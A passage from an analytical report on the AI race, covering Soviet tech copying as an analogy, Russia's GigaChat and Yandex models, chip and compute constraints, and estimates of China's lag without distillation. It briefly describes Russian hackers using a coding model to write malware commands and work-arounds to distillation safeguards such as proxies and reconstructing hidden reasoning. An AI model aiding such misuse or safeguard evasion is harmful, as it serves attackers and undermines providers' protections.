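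Copying still gave the Soviet bloc thousands of compatible computers and a library of working programs. KCSI, a London centre for the study of intelligence, says that Soviet technology theft saved Moscow significant time and resources, though it gives no figures. It's also hard to show that copying caused the lag, because a purely Soviet design would have faced the same unreliable manufacturing, small civilian market and factory managers with little incentive to improve their products. But copying did mean that the bloc could start work on each new generation only after IBM or Texas Instruments had finished theirs.

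Some Chinese executives worry about the same trap. In a July 2024 interview quoted by AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that unless China closed the gap between imitation and originality, it would "forever be a follower". The comparison with the Soviet Union is limited, because DeepSeek and Moonshot invent their own methods while they follow.

### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

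In 1949 the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and better ones than the Soviet copy. But the information Fuchs passed on kept its value for years, because even a handful of inferior Soviet bombs could destroy cities and make an American president more cautious.

Some uses of AI, such as breaking into unpatched computers, are like this. Selling AI services is more like the computer business, because customers can switch to a better product. A thief that stole one model and made no further progress would soon lose its customers.

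The shortage of chips resembles the Soviet shortage of uranium. Fuchs could not supply plutonium, and a spy who sends China a better training method does not send it the compute to use that method. Stolen weights are different, because they contain the results of the training run as well as the design. They are more like stolen plutonium than a stolen blueprint, so the Soviet case may understate what they would save at first. But China trails the best released American models by months, so stealing one could not save it the years that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union.

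## Could Russia build advanced AI on its own?

Russian companies can train a large language model from scratch, and at least two have done so. They don't have the chips to train one as capable as the best American or Chinese models, and Russian AI chips are not due until about 2029. On its own, Russia could keep building respectable models, but they would arrive late and probably fall further behind. Most Russian developers instead download a Chinese model and adapt it.

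### Who trains from scratch

Sber, a state-controlled bank also known as Sberbank, makes the GigaChat models. Yandex, Russia's main search company, makes the models behind its assistant, Alice AI. Several banks and retailers also have their own models.

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random weights and does all the pre-training itself. Continuing to train another company's open weights on Russian text is much cheaper. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Yandex's documentation, which says that starting from Alibaba's Qwen made a full training cycle about ten times as fast. The last three rows of this table come from tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, as reported in the same article.

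| Developer | Model | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat 3 Ultra | Random, according to Sber |
| Yandex | Alice AI LLM (October 2025) | Qwen3-235B |
| Yandex | AliceAI-Foundation-80B (September 2026) | Random, according to Yandex |
| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS, a mobile operator | Cotype | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Wildberries, an online retailer | BerryLM | A Qwen model |

In July 2026 Sber's head, German Gref, said that only his bank had a fully Russian large model and that Yandex merely fine-tuned Qwen. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) reports that Yandex denied this. Yandex's Alice AI LLM did start from Qwen, but the company had trained it on several trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Two months later Yandex released a model trained from random weights.

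Sber's claim to independence also needs some qualification. Its developers say in salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that they used no foreign base weights. But The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025) reported that an earlier model, GigaChat MAX, was based on DeepSeek's code, and Sber's developers said they took inspiration from DeepSeek V3. Both accounts can be true, because a company can copy a published design and still train its own weights. The GigaChat team's description of version 3.1 lists multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving method, among the main components.

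Yandex borrowed just as freely. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals with a DeepSeek method for choosing which parts of the network handle each token. Yandex also trained it partly on public collections of worked solutions, some with their original reasoning. Sber and Yandex can build models without foreign weights, but so far they have depended on foreign ideas, lately mostly from Chinese papers.

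### How good the models are

Independent test results are scarce. In March 2026, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked 22nd on MERA, a Russian leaderboard for tasks in Russian, but its own team had submitted it. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks, though this was a weak test because the journalists asked only a handful of questions.

Sber released its latest flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026, according to IT Brief UK. In the GigaChat team's own comparison, it averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025. It matched DeepSeek in Russian conversation and was slightly behind in fixing software. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests long tasks at the command line, it scored 13% and DeepSeek scored 29%.

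Sber's figures warrant some caution. GigaChat's score on a coding test jumped from 38% for an open-weight model to 87% for the closed flagship. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the jump improbably big in the June 2025 issue of his newsletter (Import AI, 2025). Sber has since published the weights of its flagships, so outsiders can now check its figures.

The software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Verified gives a rough idea of Russia's lag. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 43%, below the 49% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in October 2024, 21 months before GigaChat's release. Yandex's new model scored 54% after extra training for such tasks, a level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed 19 months earlier, in February 2025. The companies reported these scores themselves and ran the benchmark with different software. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra answers without long reasoning, so a reasoning version might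 do better. Still, a lag of a year and a half to two years is plausible, compared with about seven months for China.

Russian experts have given a longer estimate. In December 2025, an assessment on a website of the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. The estimate makes more sense as a judgement of the whole industry, including its chips, than of Russian models alone. Even a three-year lag would make those models no better than the first version of ChatGPT, from November 2022, and they are clearly better than that.

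### Chips

Western governments cut Russia off from advanced chips after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so imports probably fell by less.

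Smuggling filled part of the gap for a while. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertised a machine with room for 20 Nvidia H200s, which nobody may legally export to Russia. The GigaChat team's entry on MERA lists 32 Nvidia H100s, also under embargo. But Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in, and block it.

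The number of chips Russian developers have is uncertain. A source with inside knowledge of Sber told RFE/RL (2025) that the bank had acquired about 9,000 graphics processors since February 2022, a figure the broadcaster could not confirm. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024.

Russian companies nevertheless increased their use of graphics processors in the cloud by 507% in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. The most common card among the companies it covers was Nvidia's A4000, which is made for workstations. Such cards can run a small model for a bank's customer service, but they are poorly suited to training a large one.

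Russia will need years to replace the missing chips with its own. Baikal, a Russian chip designer, expects to launch AI accelerators in about 2029 or 2030. Russia's industrial plan sets a 2030 target for mastering 28-nanometre manufacturing, a process that dates from 2011. Russian engineers could design a more advanced chip, but they would need a foreign factory to make it.

Russia's remaining option is to buy chips from China. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values* reports that Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat when Putin visited Beijing in May 2026. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with little sympathy for Sber, but the talks are not in dispute, since a senior Sber executive declined to discuss them, calling them commercial negotiations. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, and bne IntelliNews expects Russian buyers to wait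 years. Chinese sellers also risk American sanctions if they supply Russia.

### What one exaflop would buy

Under its national AI strategy, Russia aims to expand its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If Russia met that target and devoted all of the capacity to a single training run, it would do 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, assuming it got 40% of the theoretical speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run cluster.

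- A model like DeepSeek-R1, at Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.
- A model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the mark that GPT-4 was the first to pass, would take 1.25 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 40 years.

The calculation doesn't account for experiments, breakdowns or serving customers, so the real times would be longer. But it also assumes that Russia's exaflop is measured in the 16-bit arithmetic developers commonly use for training, which is probably wrong.

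GigaChat 3 Ultra shows why. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 36 billion weights in use and 14 trillion training tokens, so the run took about

6 × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That would have taken Sber more than three years at 40% of 0.073 exaflop, with every other computer in the count idle. Either Russia had far more computing power by then, or the 0.073 figure measures something else.

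The target probably measures supercomputers. Seven Russian machines on the 2022 Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers, had a combined speed of about 0.074 exaflop, almost exactly the strategy's starting point. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. If the target is also in 64-bit operations, one exaflop would train R1 in about eight days and the larger model in a little over two and a half years.

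Russia's prospects look considerably better on this more generous reading, but a frontier model is still out of reach. One exaflop would equal about 1,000 H100s if it means 16-bit arithmetic, and about 15,000 if it means 64-bit. Even if Russia meets the higher version of its target in 2030, it will have about 0.5% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026. The target may leave out private clusters that never entered the ranking, but those clusters would have to contain an enormous number of unreported chips to change the conclusion.

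### People and money

More than 100,000 technology professionals have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*. Most were probably ordinary programmers, and nobody has published a reliable count of the AI researchers among them. The national strategy plans for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. That could make up for the number of people who left, but replacing those who have run large training projects takes longer. KCSI puts Russia's AI research capacity at a twentieth to a thirtieth of America's or China's, and ranks Russia's best university 213th in the world for AI research output.

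Russian companies' combined budget for AI hardware is $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, according to bne IntelliNews. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $635 billion to $725 billion in 2026, about 250 to 480 times as much. The American figure covers all their capital spending, including buildings, so the ratio for AI hardware alone is smaller. Russia would also struggle to power many more chips. Its data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while a single xAI campus near Memphis runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the developers are, have been refusing to connect new data centres.

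A small model is well within Russia's means. Yandex has not disclosed the cost of its new model, but outside estimates for the main training run start at 150 million to 450 million roubles (about $2 million to $6 million). Another expert put it at four billion roubles (about $50 million) if Yandex had rented Nvidia systems. The model uses only three billion weights per token, so by the formula above its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth as much as GigaChat 3 Ultra. A thousand H100s could do that in about ten days at 40% of full speed, or in a few weeks at a rate more typical for such a design.

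### The best case for Russia

Russia still produces very good mathematicians. In 2026, a machine learning degree run by Sber, Yandex and five universities admitted 156 students, 80% of whom had won prizes in academic olympiads, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026). More than 20,000 students take courses that Yandex runs with universities, a third more than a year earlier.

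Yandex's technical report shows what such people can do with limited means. Yandex rebuilt its training data, tested designs and trained the new model in about six months. Early on, the model's internal signals grew out of control at the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) that Yandex had calculated from its formulas. Its engineers reproduced the fault in a version with fewer layers, which took less compute to experiment on. They tried several published remedies, but each one failed, made the model worse or slowed training by about 5%. Then they found that a small penalty on large signals fixed the problem without measurably slowing training or making the model worse.

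Yandex also saved computing power when filtering its data. The best program for picking out factual web pages would have needed more than 200,000 hours of chip time to process the whole collection. Yandex first ran filters that needed less computing power, which left only 5% of the pages for that program to process. This cut the work more than tenfold while keeping about 95% of the useful pages.

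On the harder test of facts in Russian, which Yandex wrote itself, its model scored 68%, against 65% for a DeepSeek model with more than three times as many weights. On an English test of general knowledge, Yandex's model scored 79% to DeepSeek's 89%. In competition mathematics it matched or beat the open base models that Yandex compared it with, but none of those was a frontier model. A spokesman for Sber, a competitor of Yandex, made the fair point to Vedomosti that there were already many compact models and that a country's place in the AI race depends on its flagship models.

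Free Chinese models make Russia's position much less desperate, because a bank or ministry that can run Qwen or DeepSeek on its own computers doesn't need a Russian frontier model. Sber wants to meet the same need abroad by selling AI systems to countries that can't build their own. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, says the early versions may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign systems, but will be affordable and easy to adapt.

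Gateway House, an Indian think tank, considers Russia's achievement distinctive for a country under such heavy sanctions. It cites GigaChat, YandexGPT and an AI system for reading medical scans that 2,000 hospitals use. Putin goes further and counts Russia among the three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive government and military work. That claim is easier to defend if it means only that a Russian company trained the weights, but France's Mistral also trains its own models, which casts doubt on the count of three.

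Russia can do a great deal of harm with AI that lags years behind the frontier, and many military uses don't need a large language model. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2U attack drones found a computer able to recognise targets, but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The V2U's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module, and its programs have to do little more than recognise terrain and vehicles. Russian military hackers have also used a Qwen coding model to write commands for malware during an attack.

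According to CSIS, Russia's own AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, describes Russia's access to computing power as limited, and focuses on applying methods that others have developed. That focus is sensible for a country with few chips, but it is close to an official admission that Russia is not trying to build advanced AI alone.

### Are institutions the deeper problem?

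Some economists think that more chips would not be enough. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, recalls a 2016 forum in St Petersburg where Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, told his hosts, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant that Russia had often invented new technology but failed to build businesses on it, because it lacked secure property rights, political competition and independent courts.

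Kiselev's best evidence is what Russian founders have done elsewhere. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Former employees of the bank Tinkoff built Plata, a fast-growing digital bank in Latin America. Tinkoff, now called T-Bank, makes one of the models in the table above. Its founder, Oleg Tinkov, says the Kremlin forced him to sell his stake after he criticised the war. An entrepreneur who has watched this happen has good reason to build the next company abroad.

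But the lack of political competition and independent courts can't fully explain why Russia is behind, because China lacks them too and has DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Sanctions would have kept Nebius from signing its contract from Moscow even if Russia's courts were perfect. The two countries' language models were also closer in 2022. Yandex released the weights of YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model, that June, two months before Z.ai released GLM-130B. Z.ai has since nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, while Yandex spent much of that time adapting Qwen.

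In 2022, Russia's access to chips shrank, more engineers left, and foreigners became less willing to invest, while its institutions changed little. The war and the sanctions therefore probably explain more of the recent divergence than Graham's older complaint about those institutions. His complaint better explains why lifting the sanctions might not be enough. Russian founders face political risks similar to those in China, but they can expect a much smaller reward because they lack China's enormous home market and plentiful private capital.

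### From American to Chinese technology

Before 2022, Russian companies rented computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Russian programmers were strong in algorithms but bought their processors from the West. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* traces this reliance on Western processors partly to the collapse of the Soviet microelectronics industry, many of whose main factories ended up in other countries.

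The change has gone furthest in AI models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its cloud platform for businesses, while Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight model processed 7.5%. Yandex's share overstates Russia's independence, because its Alice AI LLM began as Qwen. On MTS's cloud platform, use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times as high as in all of 2025. Customers choose Chinese models because they are good and cheap, and because sanctions make Western services hard to pay for.

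Russia is coming to depend on China for models, but it still depends on smuggled American chips to run them. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in captured Russian drones. American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while China had supplied less than 9% of all the components. Russian companies also train on Nvidia chips. Yandex's report describes software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

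A Chinese decision to stop helping would hurt Russia less at first than the American one did, because Alibaba can't recall weights that Russians have already downloaded. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing new ones, Russian developers would have to improve the old ones themselves with very little compute.

Russia's first general AI law, in force since 1 September 2026, is an attempt to reconcile this dependence with the Kremlin's demand for independence. It creates two categories for models with at least a billion weights. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have open licences, so models built on Qwen can qualify. Both kinds must run and store their data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and must pass a check for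 compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, says the law will entrench Sber and Yandex as a duopoly. Its effect will depend largely on detailed rules that the government is still writing and that take effect in March 2027. Vedomosti describes a sovereign model as one with entirely Russian code, architecture and infrastructure. Yandex calls its new model fully sovereign, but the design includes two of Moonshot's inventions and the training software is for Nvidia chips. If officials applied Vedomosti's description literally, Yandex's model and GigaChat probably wouldn't qualify.

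## How far behind would China be if the American inputs stopped?

Most published estimates put China's best models about a year behind without American help, compared with about seven months now. The highest goes up to two years. These estimates mostly assume that China loses distillation but keeps its American chips and its access to American papers. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for losing all three. A rough calculation, on harsh assumptions, puts China about two and a half years behind after three years without them, though by then it would have passed today's American level.

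### Turning chips into months

The most often repeated estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the source of several of the chip figures above. According to ChinaTalk, IFP finds that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the US a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1's solutions to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a survey on a trading-news site, IFP measures capability on Epoch AI's index.

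Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out at 3.25 months per doubling:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ *R*,

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Distillation's 6.5 months are then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. With four times as many, their disadvantage would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold, and the remaining two doublings would leave them 6.5 months behind.

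Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so even a very large compute advantage gives a lead of a modest number of months. By IFP's conversion, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, a 50-fold advantage about 18, and a hundredfold advantage about 22. Small errors in *R* therefore change the estimate little. If the true ratio were 32, the lead would be 16 months instead of 13.

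The bigger problem is deciding which compute ratio to use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at five times China's and forecasts a US lead of three to six months. Under IFP's conversion, a fivefold advantage equals a lead of 7.5 months. But the ratio between the leading developers may differ from the national one. In the project's scenario of a pooled Chinese effort, the leading American company has at most twice as much compute as that effort, which converts to a lead of 3.25 months or less.

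*Why America Wins* also reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions made their compute 60% more expensive. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute, which converts to a Chinese lag of just under nine months.

### What each estimate takes away

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the present lag at 3 to 6 months and reports Saif Khan's view that it could almost double without distillation, to a little under 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months without any kind of fast following. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* expects a US lead of 12 to 24 months if the US government both stops distillation and closes the gaps in its chip controls.

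| Estimate | Lag without the inputs | What China loses | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | almost 6 to 12 months | Distillation | American chips and published research |
| IFP | 13 months | Distillation | American chips, including rented ones, and published research |
| ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 months | Distillation, late purchases, theft and copied methods | American chips |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | Distillation, smuggled and rented chips | Published research |

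The four estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk builds on IFP's figure. Khan co-wrote an IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), so his estimate may draw on the same work.

The estimates also come from people with policies to recommend. Fist and colleagues want tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, and government help against distillation. Anthropic wants much the same. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own AI development without losing its lead, an argument that is stronger the more China depends on American progress. Ahmed notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains.

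ChinaTalk's figure looks low by its author's own reasoning. It combines a present lag of about seven months with slightly more than IFP's 6.5 months for fast following. Including the two months the author allows for American models kept in-house would bring the total to at least 15.5 months.

On IFP's scale, the 12-month lead at the low end of Anthropic's range corresponds to about 13 times the follower's compute, and the 24-month lead at the high end to about 170 times. The lower figure is close to the present ratio, but the higher one exceeds the highest estimate of the American advantage in a year's chip production, which was 111 times. For the lead to reach 24 months, the chip controls would have to work extremely well, or Chinese research would have to slow down too.

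The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, thinks that without distillation the US lead might be far larger than seven months, but it gives no number. Its paper *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that this regularity suggests a cycle of distilling and releasing rather than independent innovation. This is weak evidence, because two countries that improve at the same speed will stay the same distance apart even if neither copies anything.

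All of these figures apply only if distillation stops completely, and American companies have not managed to stop it. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

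A partial crackdown would have a smaller effect. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind and the lag rose to nine months, the upper end of Ahmed's press estimate, distillation would still save four months. That is equivalent to having about 2.3 times as many chips, down from four times.

### How well does the 13-month estimate hold up?

IFP's calculation ends at 6.5 months, almost exactly the measured lag, but the match adds little support because the evidence on distillation is imprecise enough to fit many different lags. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If that means three to eight times, distillation is worth about five to ten months, and the calculation could end anywhere between three and eight months. An analyst who already knew the measured lag could easily settle on fourfold to match it, whether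 or not IFP did.

The calculation also attributes the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5 to distillation. That is right only if buying later at lower prices and clever engineering at DeepSeek and Moonshot had no effect, or if some Chinese disadvantage cancelled them out. A shortage of experienced staff might have offset them, but an exact balance would be a coincidence.

Comparing individual models gives IFP some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it labels likely. By these estimates, GPT-5 took almost 16 times as much compute. Kimi K2 Thinking was a little under seven months behind when it came out, about half the lag the conversion predicts. Something made up for several months' worth of compute, but this comparison can't show whether it was distillation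 or efficient methods.

If Chinese companies give their biggest training runs priority, as RAND suggests they can, the ratio of national compute totals exaggerates their disadvantage in building the best model. But for these two models, at least, the training runs differed by about as much as the laboratories' total compute.

Compute explains the lag much less well over shorter periods. The lag on Epoch AI's index has ranged from four to 14 months, and for compute alone to produce that range, the American compute advantage would have had to vary between about twofold and twentyfold. Release dates and sudden advances such as R1 more likely explain the variation. IFP's 13 months is therefore best read as an average over several releases.

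People who train models disagree about whether distillation helps as much as IFP supposes. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February "very mixed". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It adds that China has plenty of experts who could write equally good training data. On this view, Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people to write the data.

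If that is right, Chinese laboratories would have to spend money and some time finding other sources of data if distillation ended, but the lag might later shrink again. Still, a good start can greatly reduce the reinforcement learning a model needs, and experts take longer than Claude to write millions of solutions. The Zyphra argument is a good reason to think the loss would be partly temporary, but a weaker reason to think it would be small.

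The effect would also vary between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs rely on distillation because they lack data, while labs inside large technology companies can use records from the parent company's other businesses. The national lag depends only on the best Chinese model, so a company like ByteDance or Alibaba could limit the damage if Moonshot and DeepSeek fell back. As evidence, Interconnected noted that Anthropic had not caught the large companies distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of doing so, which removed that support, and ByteDance is already falling behind without distillation.

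### The time needed to reach a fixed level

A follower with less compute can reach the leader's present level by acquiring more compute and by using algorithms that need less of it. Let *g* be the yearly growth of its compute and *a* the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If *a* is 3, training a model to a given level next year will take a third of the compute it takes now.

After *t* years, the follower's training is worth (*a* × *g*)ᵗ times as much as today. If the leader now has *R* times the follower's compute and both know the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level when (*a* × *g*)ᵗ = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

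*t* = ln *R* / ln(*a* × *g*).

Setting *g* = 2 fits IFP's forecast that China's compute will nearly double in 2027. With *R* = 16 and *a* = 3, the follower needs 2.77 / 1.79 = 1.55 years, or about 19 months. With *a* = 6, it needs 2.77 / 2.48 = 1.12 years, or about 13 months.

That last figure agrees with IFP's because the two calculations make almost the same assumption in different forms, so neither confirms the other. A lead of 3.25 months per doubling implies that a year of the leader's progress is worth a nearly 13-fold increase in compute. With *a* = 6 and *g* = 2, it is worth a 12-fold increase.

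The table shows how many months the follower needs for several values of *a* and *R*, always with *g* = 2. The ratios of 43 and 111 are the lower and upper ends of IFP's range for American chip production relative to Huawei's in 2026.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*a*) | *R* = 16 | *R* = 43 | *R* = 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 48 months | 65 months | 82 months |
| 3 | 19 months | 25 months | 32 months |
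| 6 | 13 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |

The top row helps in thinking about extreme isolation. Even if Chinese researchers never found another improvement, doubling their compute every year would take them from a sixteenfold disadvantage to the present American level in four years.

Better algorithms can also make up for a compute disadvantage without more chips. If *a* stayed at 3 and China's compute never grew, a sixteenfold disadvantage would take two and a half years to overcome, and a thousandfold disadvantage just over six. This is the basis of the argument that efficiency gains eventually bring any fixed level within reach. As long as *a* × *g* is greater than 1, a larger *R* delays China but doesn't prevent it from reaching that level.

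This argument has limits. Researchers could run out of ways to make training more efficient, because any given skill must require some minimum amount of compute. The formula also counts only compute, but a follower may lack good practice tasks too. These objections are stronger for levels far beyond today's. The present American level is only a few doublings away, so only a very abrupt end to progress would keep China from reaching it.

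### How fast does efficiency improve?

Everything in that table depends on *a*, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on this kind of progress, including the one over how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 so quickly with less training compute.

The value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. With a sixteenfold disadvantage and compute that doubles each year, this range gives a delay of 14 to 26 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it is weak evidence about the gains from reasoning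 and agent training since 2024.

MIRI's estimates of *a* are far higher, with a median of 16 and a preferred figure of 60. MIRI measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. A commenter on the MIRI analysis objects that a few wasteful models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the result. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The commenter expects that excluding these models would give results similar to those of earlier work, but does not report having tried it.

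If the original model was trained wastefully, catch-up progress overstates the gain from new research. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with four times as much compute as the best methods of the day require. A year later, the best methods need only a third as much compute as before, and a competitor matches the model with a twelfth of what the company used. Catch-up progress is twelvefold, but new research accounts for only a threefold gain. The other fourfold gain came from avoiding the company's waste, and the competitor can't repeat it the next year.

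The catch-up figure is still relevant for China, which has to match actual American models even if they are wasteful. But the figure includes the benefits of fast following, which a laboratory would lose if it were cut off from American work.

Comparing o1 with R1 raises the same difficulty. DeepSeek's improved R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. If it used a tenth of the compute, as Epoch AI guesses, the compute needed fell at a rate of about 26-fold a year, much faster than Ho and colleagues estimate. But that figure includes the effect of whatever DeepSeek learned from OpenAI and of any compute OpenAI wasted on o1.

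The measured lag therefore doesn't show how much China depends on distillation. If *a* is 6 and distillation helps as much as having four times as many chips, the formula gives a lag of 6.7 months. If *a* is 60 and distillation gives no separate advantage, it gives seven months. Both fit the data. In the first case, ending distillation would double the lag. In the second, the effect would depend on how much of the sixtyfold gain comes from copying, which nobody has measured. Choosing between the two cases would take separate evidence, such as the progress of a strong Chinese laboratory that had truly stopped distilling, and ByteDance may eventually provide some.

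### Losing the chips and the ideas as well

The delay from the formula stays constant only if both countries progress at the same rate. If isolation slows China, the lag grows. Let *r* be China's speed as a fraction of America's, as in the earlier calculation about stolen weights. After *t* months the lag is

lag = starting lag + *t* × (1 − *r*), where *r* = ln(*a* × *g* for China) / ln(*a* × *g* for the United States).

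Suppose the American figures remain *a* = 6 and *g* = 2, while China manages only *a* = 3 without new American ideas. Then *r* is about 0.72, and China falls another 3.3 months behind every year.

Losing American chips would increase China's starting lag and reduce its speed. According to Heffernan, IFP puts China's stock at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including about 1.7 million from domestic chips and roughly a million from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China lost only the rented chips, *R* would rise from 16 to about 20, adding just over a month to the lag. The effect would probably be larger than that, because rented chips are especially useful for training. If China lost all its American chips, *R* would rise to about 43. Its domestic stock would then grow about 1.75-fold in 2027, on IFP's figures, instead of doubling.

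| What China loses | *R* | *a* × *g* for China | Time to reach today's American level | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 13 months | 13 months |
| Distillation and half the efficiency gain | 16 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 19 months | 23 months |
| These and all American chips | 43 | 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 | 27 months | 30 months |

The last row is harsher than the cut-off case, in which the American chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years. It is also too generous in one way, because many of the chips IFP counts as domestic probably contain foreign memory or silicon from Taiwan. The gain of 3 for an isolated China is an assumption. Chinese laboratories already make many improvements themselves, and American companies publish much less than they used to, so China might lose fewer ideas than this assumes. But Chinese researchers would also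 have less compute for experiments, which could reduce the gain further.

These lags would build up gradually after a cut-off. China's best model would be no worse than before, so the lag could grow by at most one month per month. Taken literally, the first row means that Chinese progress would stop for more than six months, because new models trained without American answers would at first be no better than the old ones. In practice, developers would keep the transcripts they had already collected, continue training their existing models and use those models as teachers. If China kept improving at 70% of the American pace, the lag would take about 20 months to grow from seven months to 13.

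## Could China take the lead, or keep going if American progress slowed?

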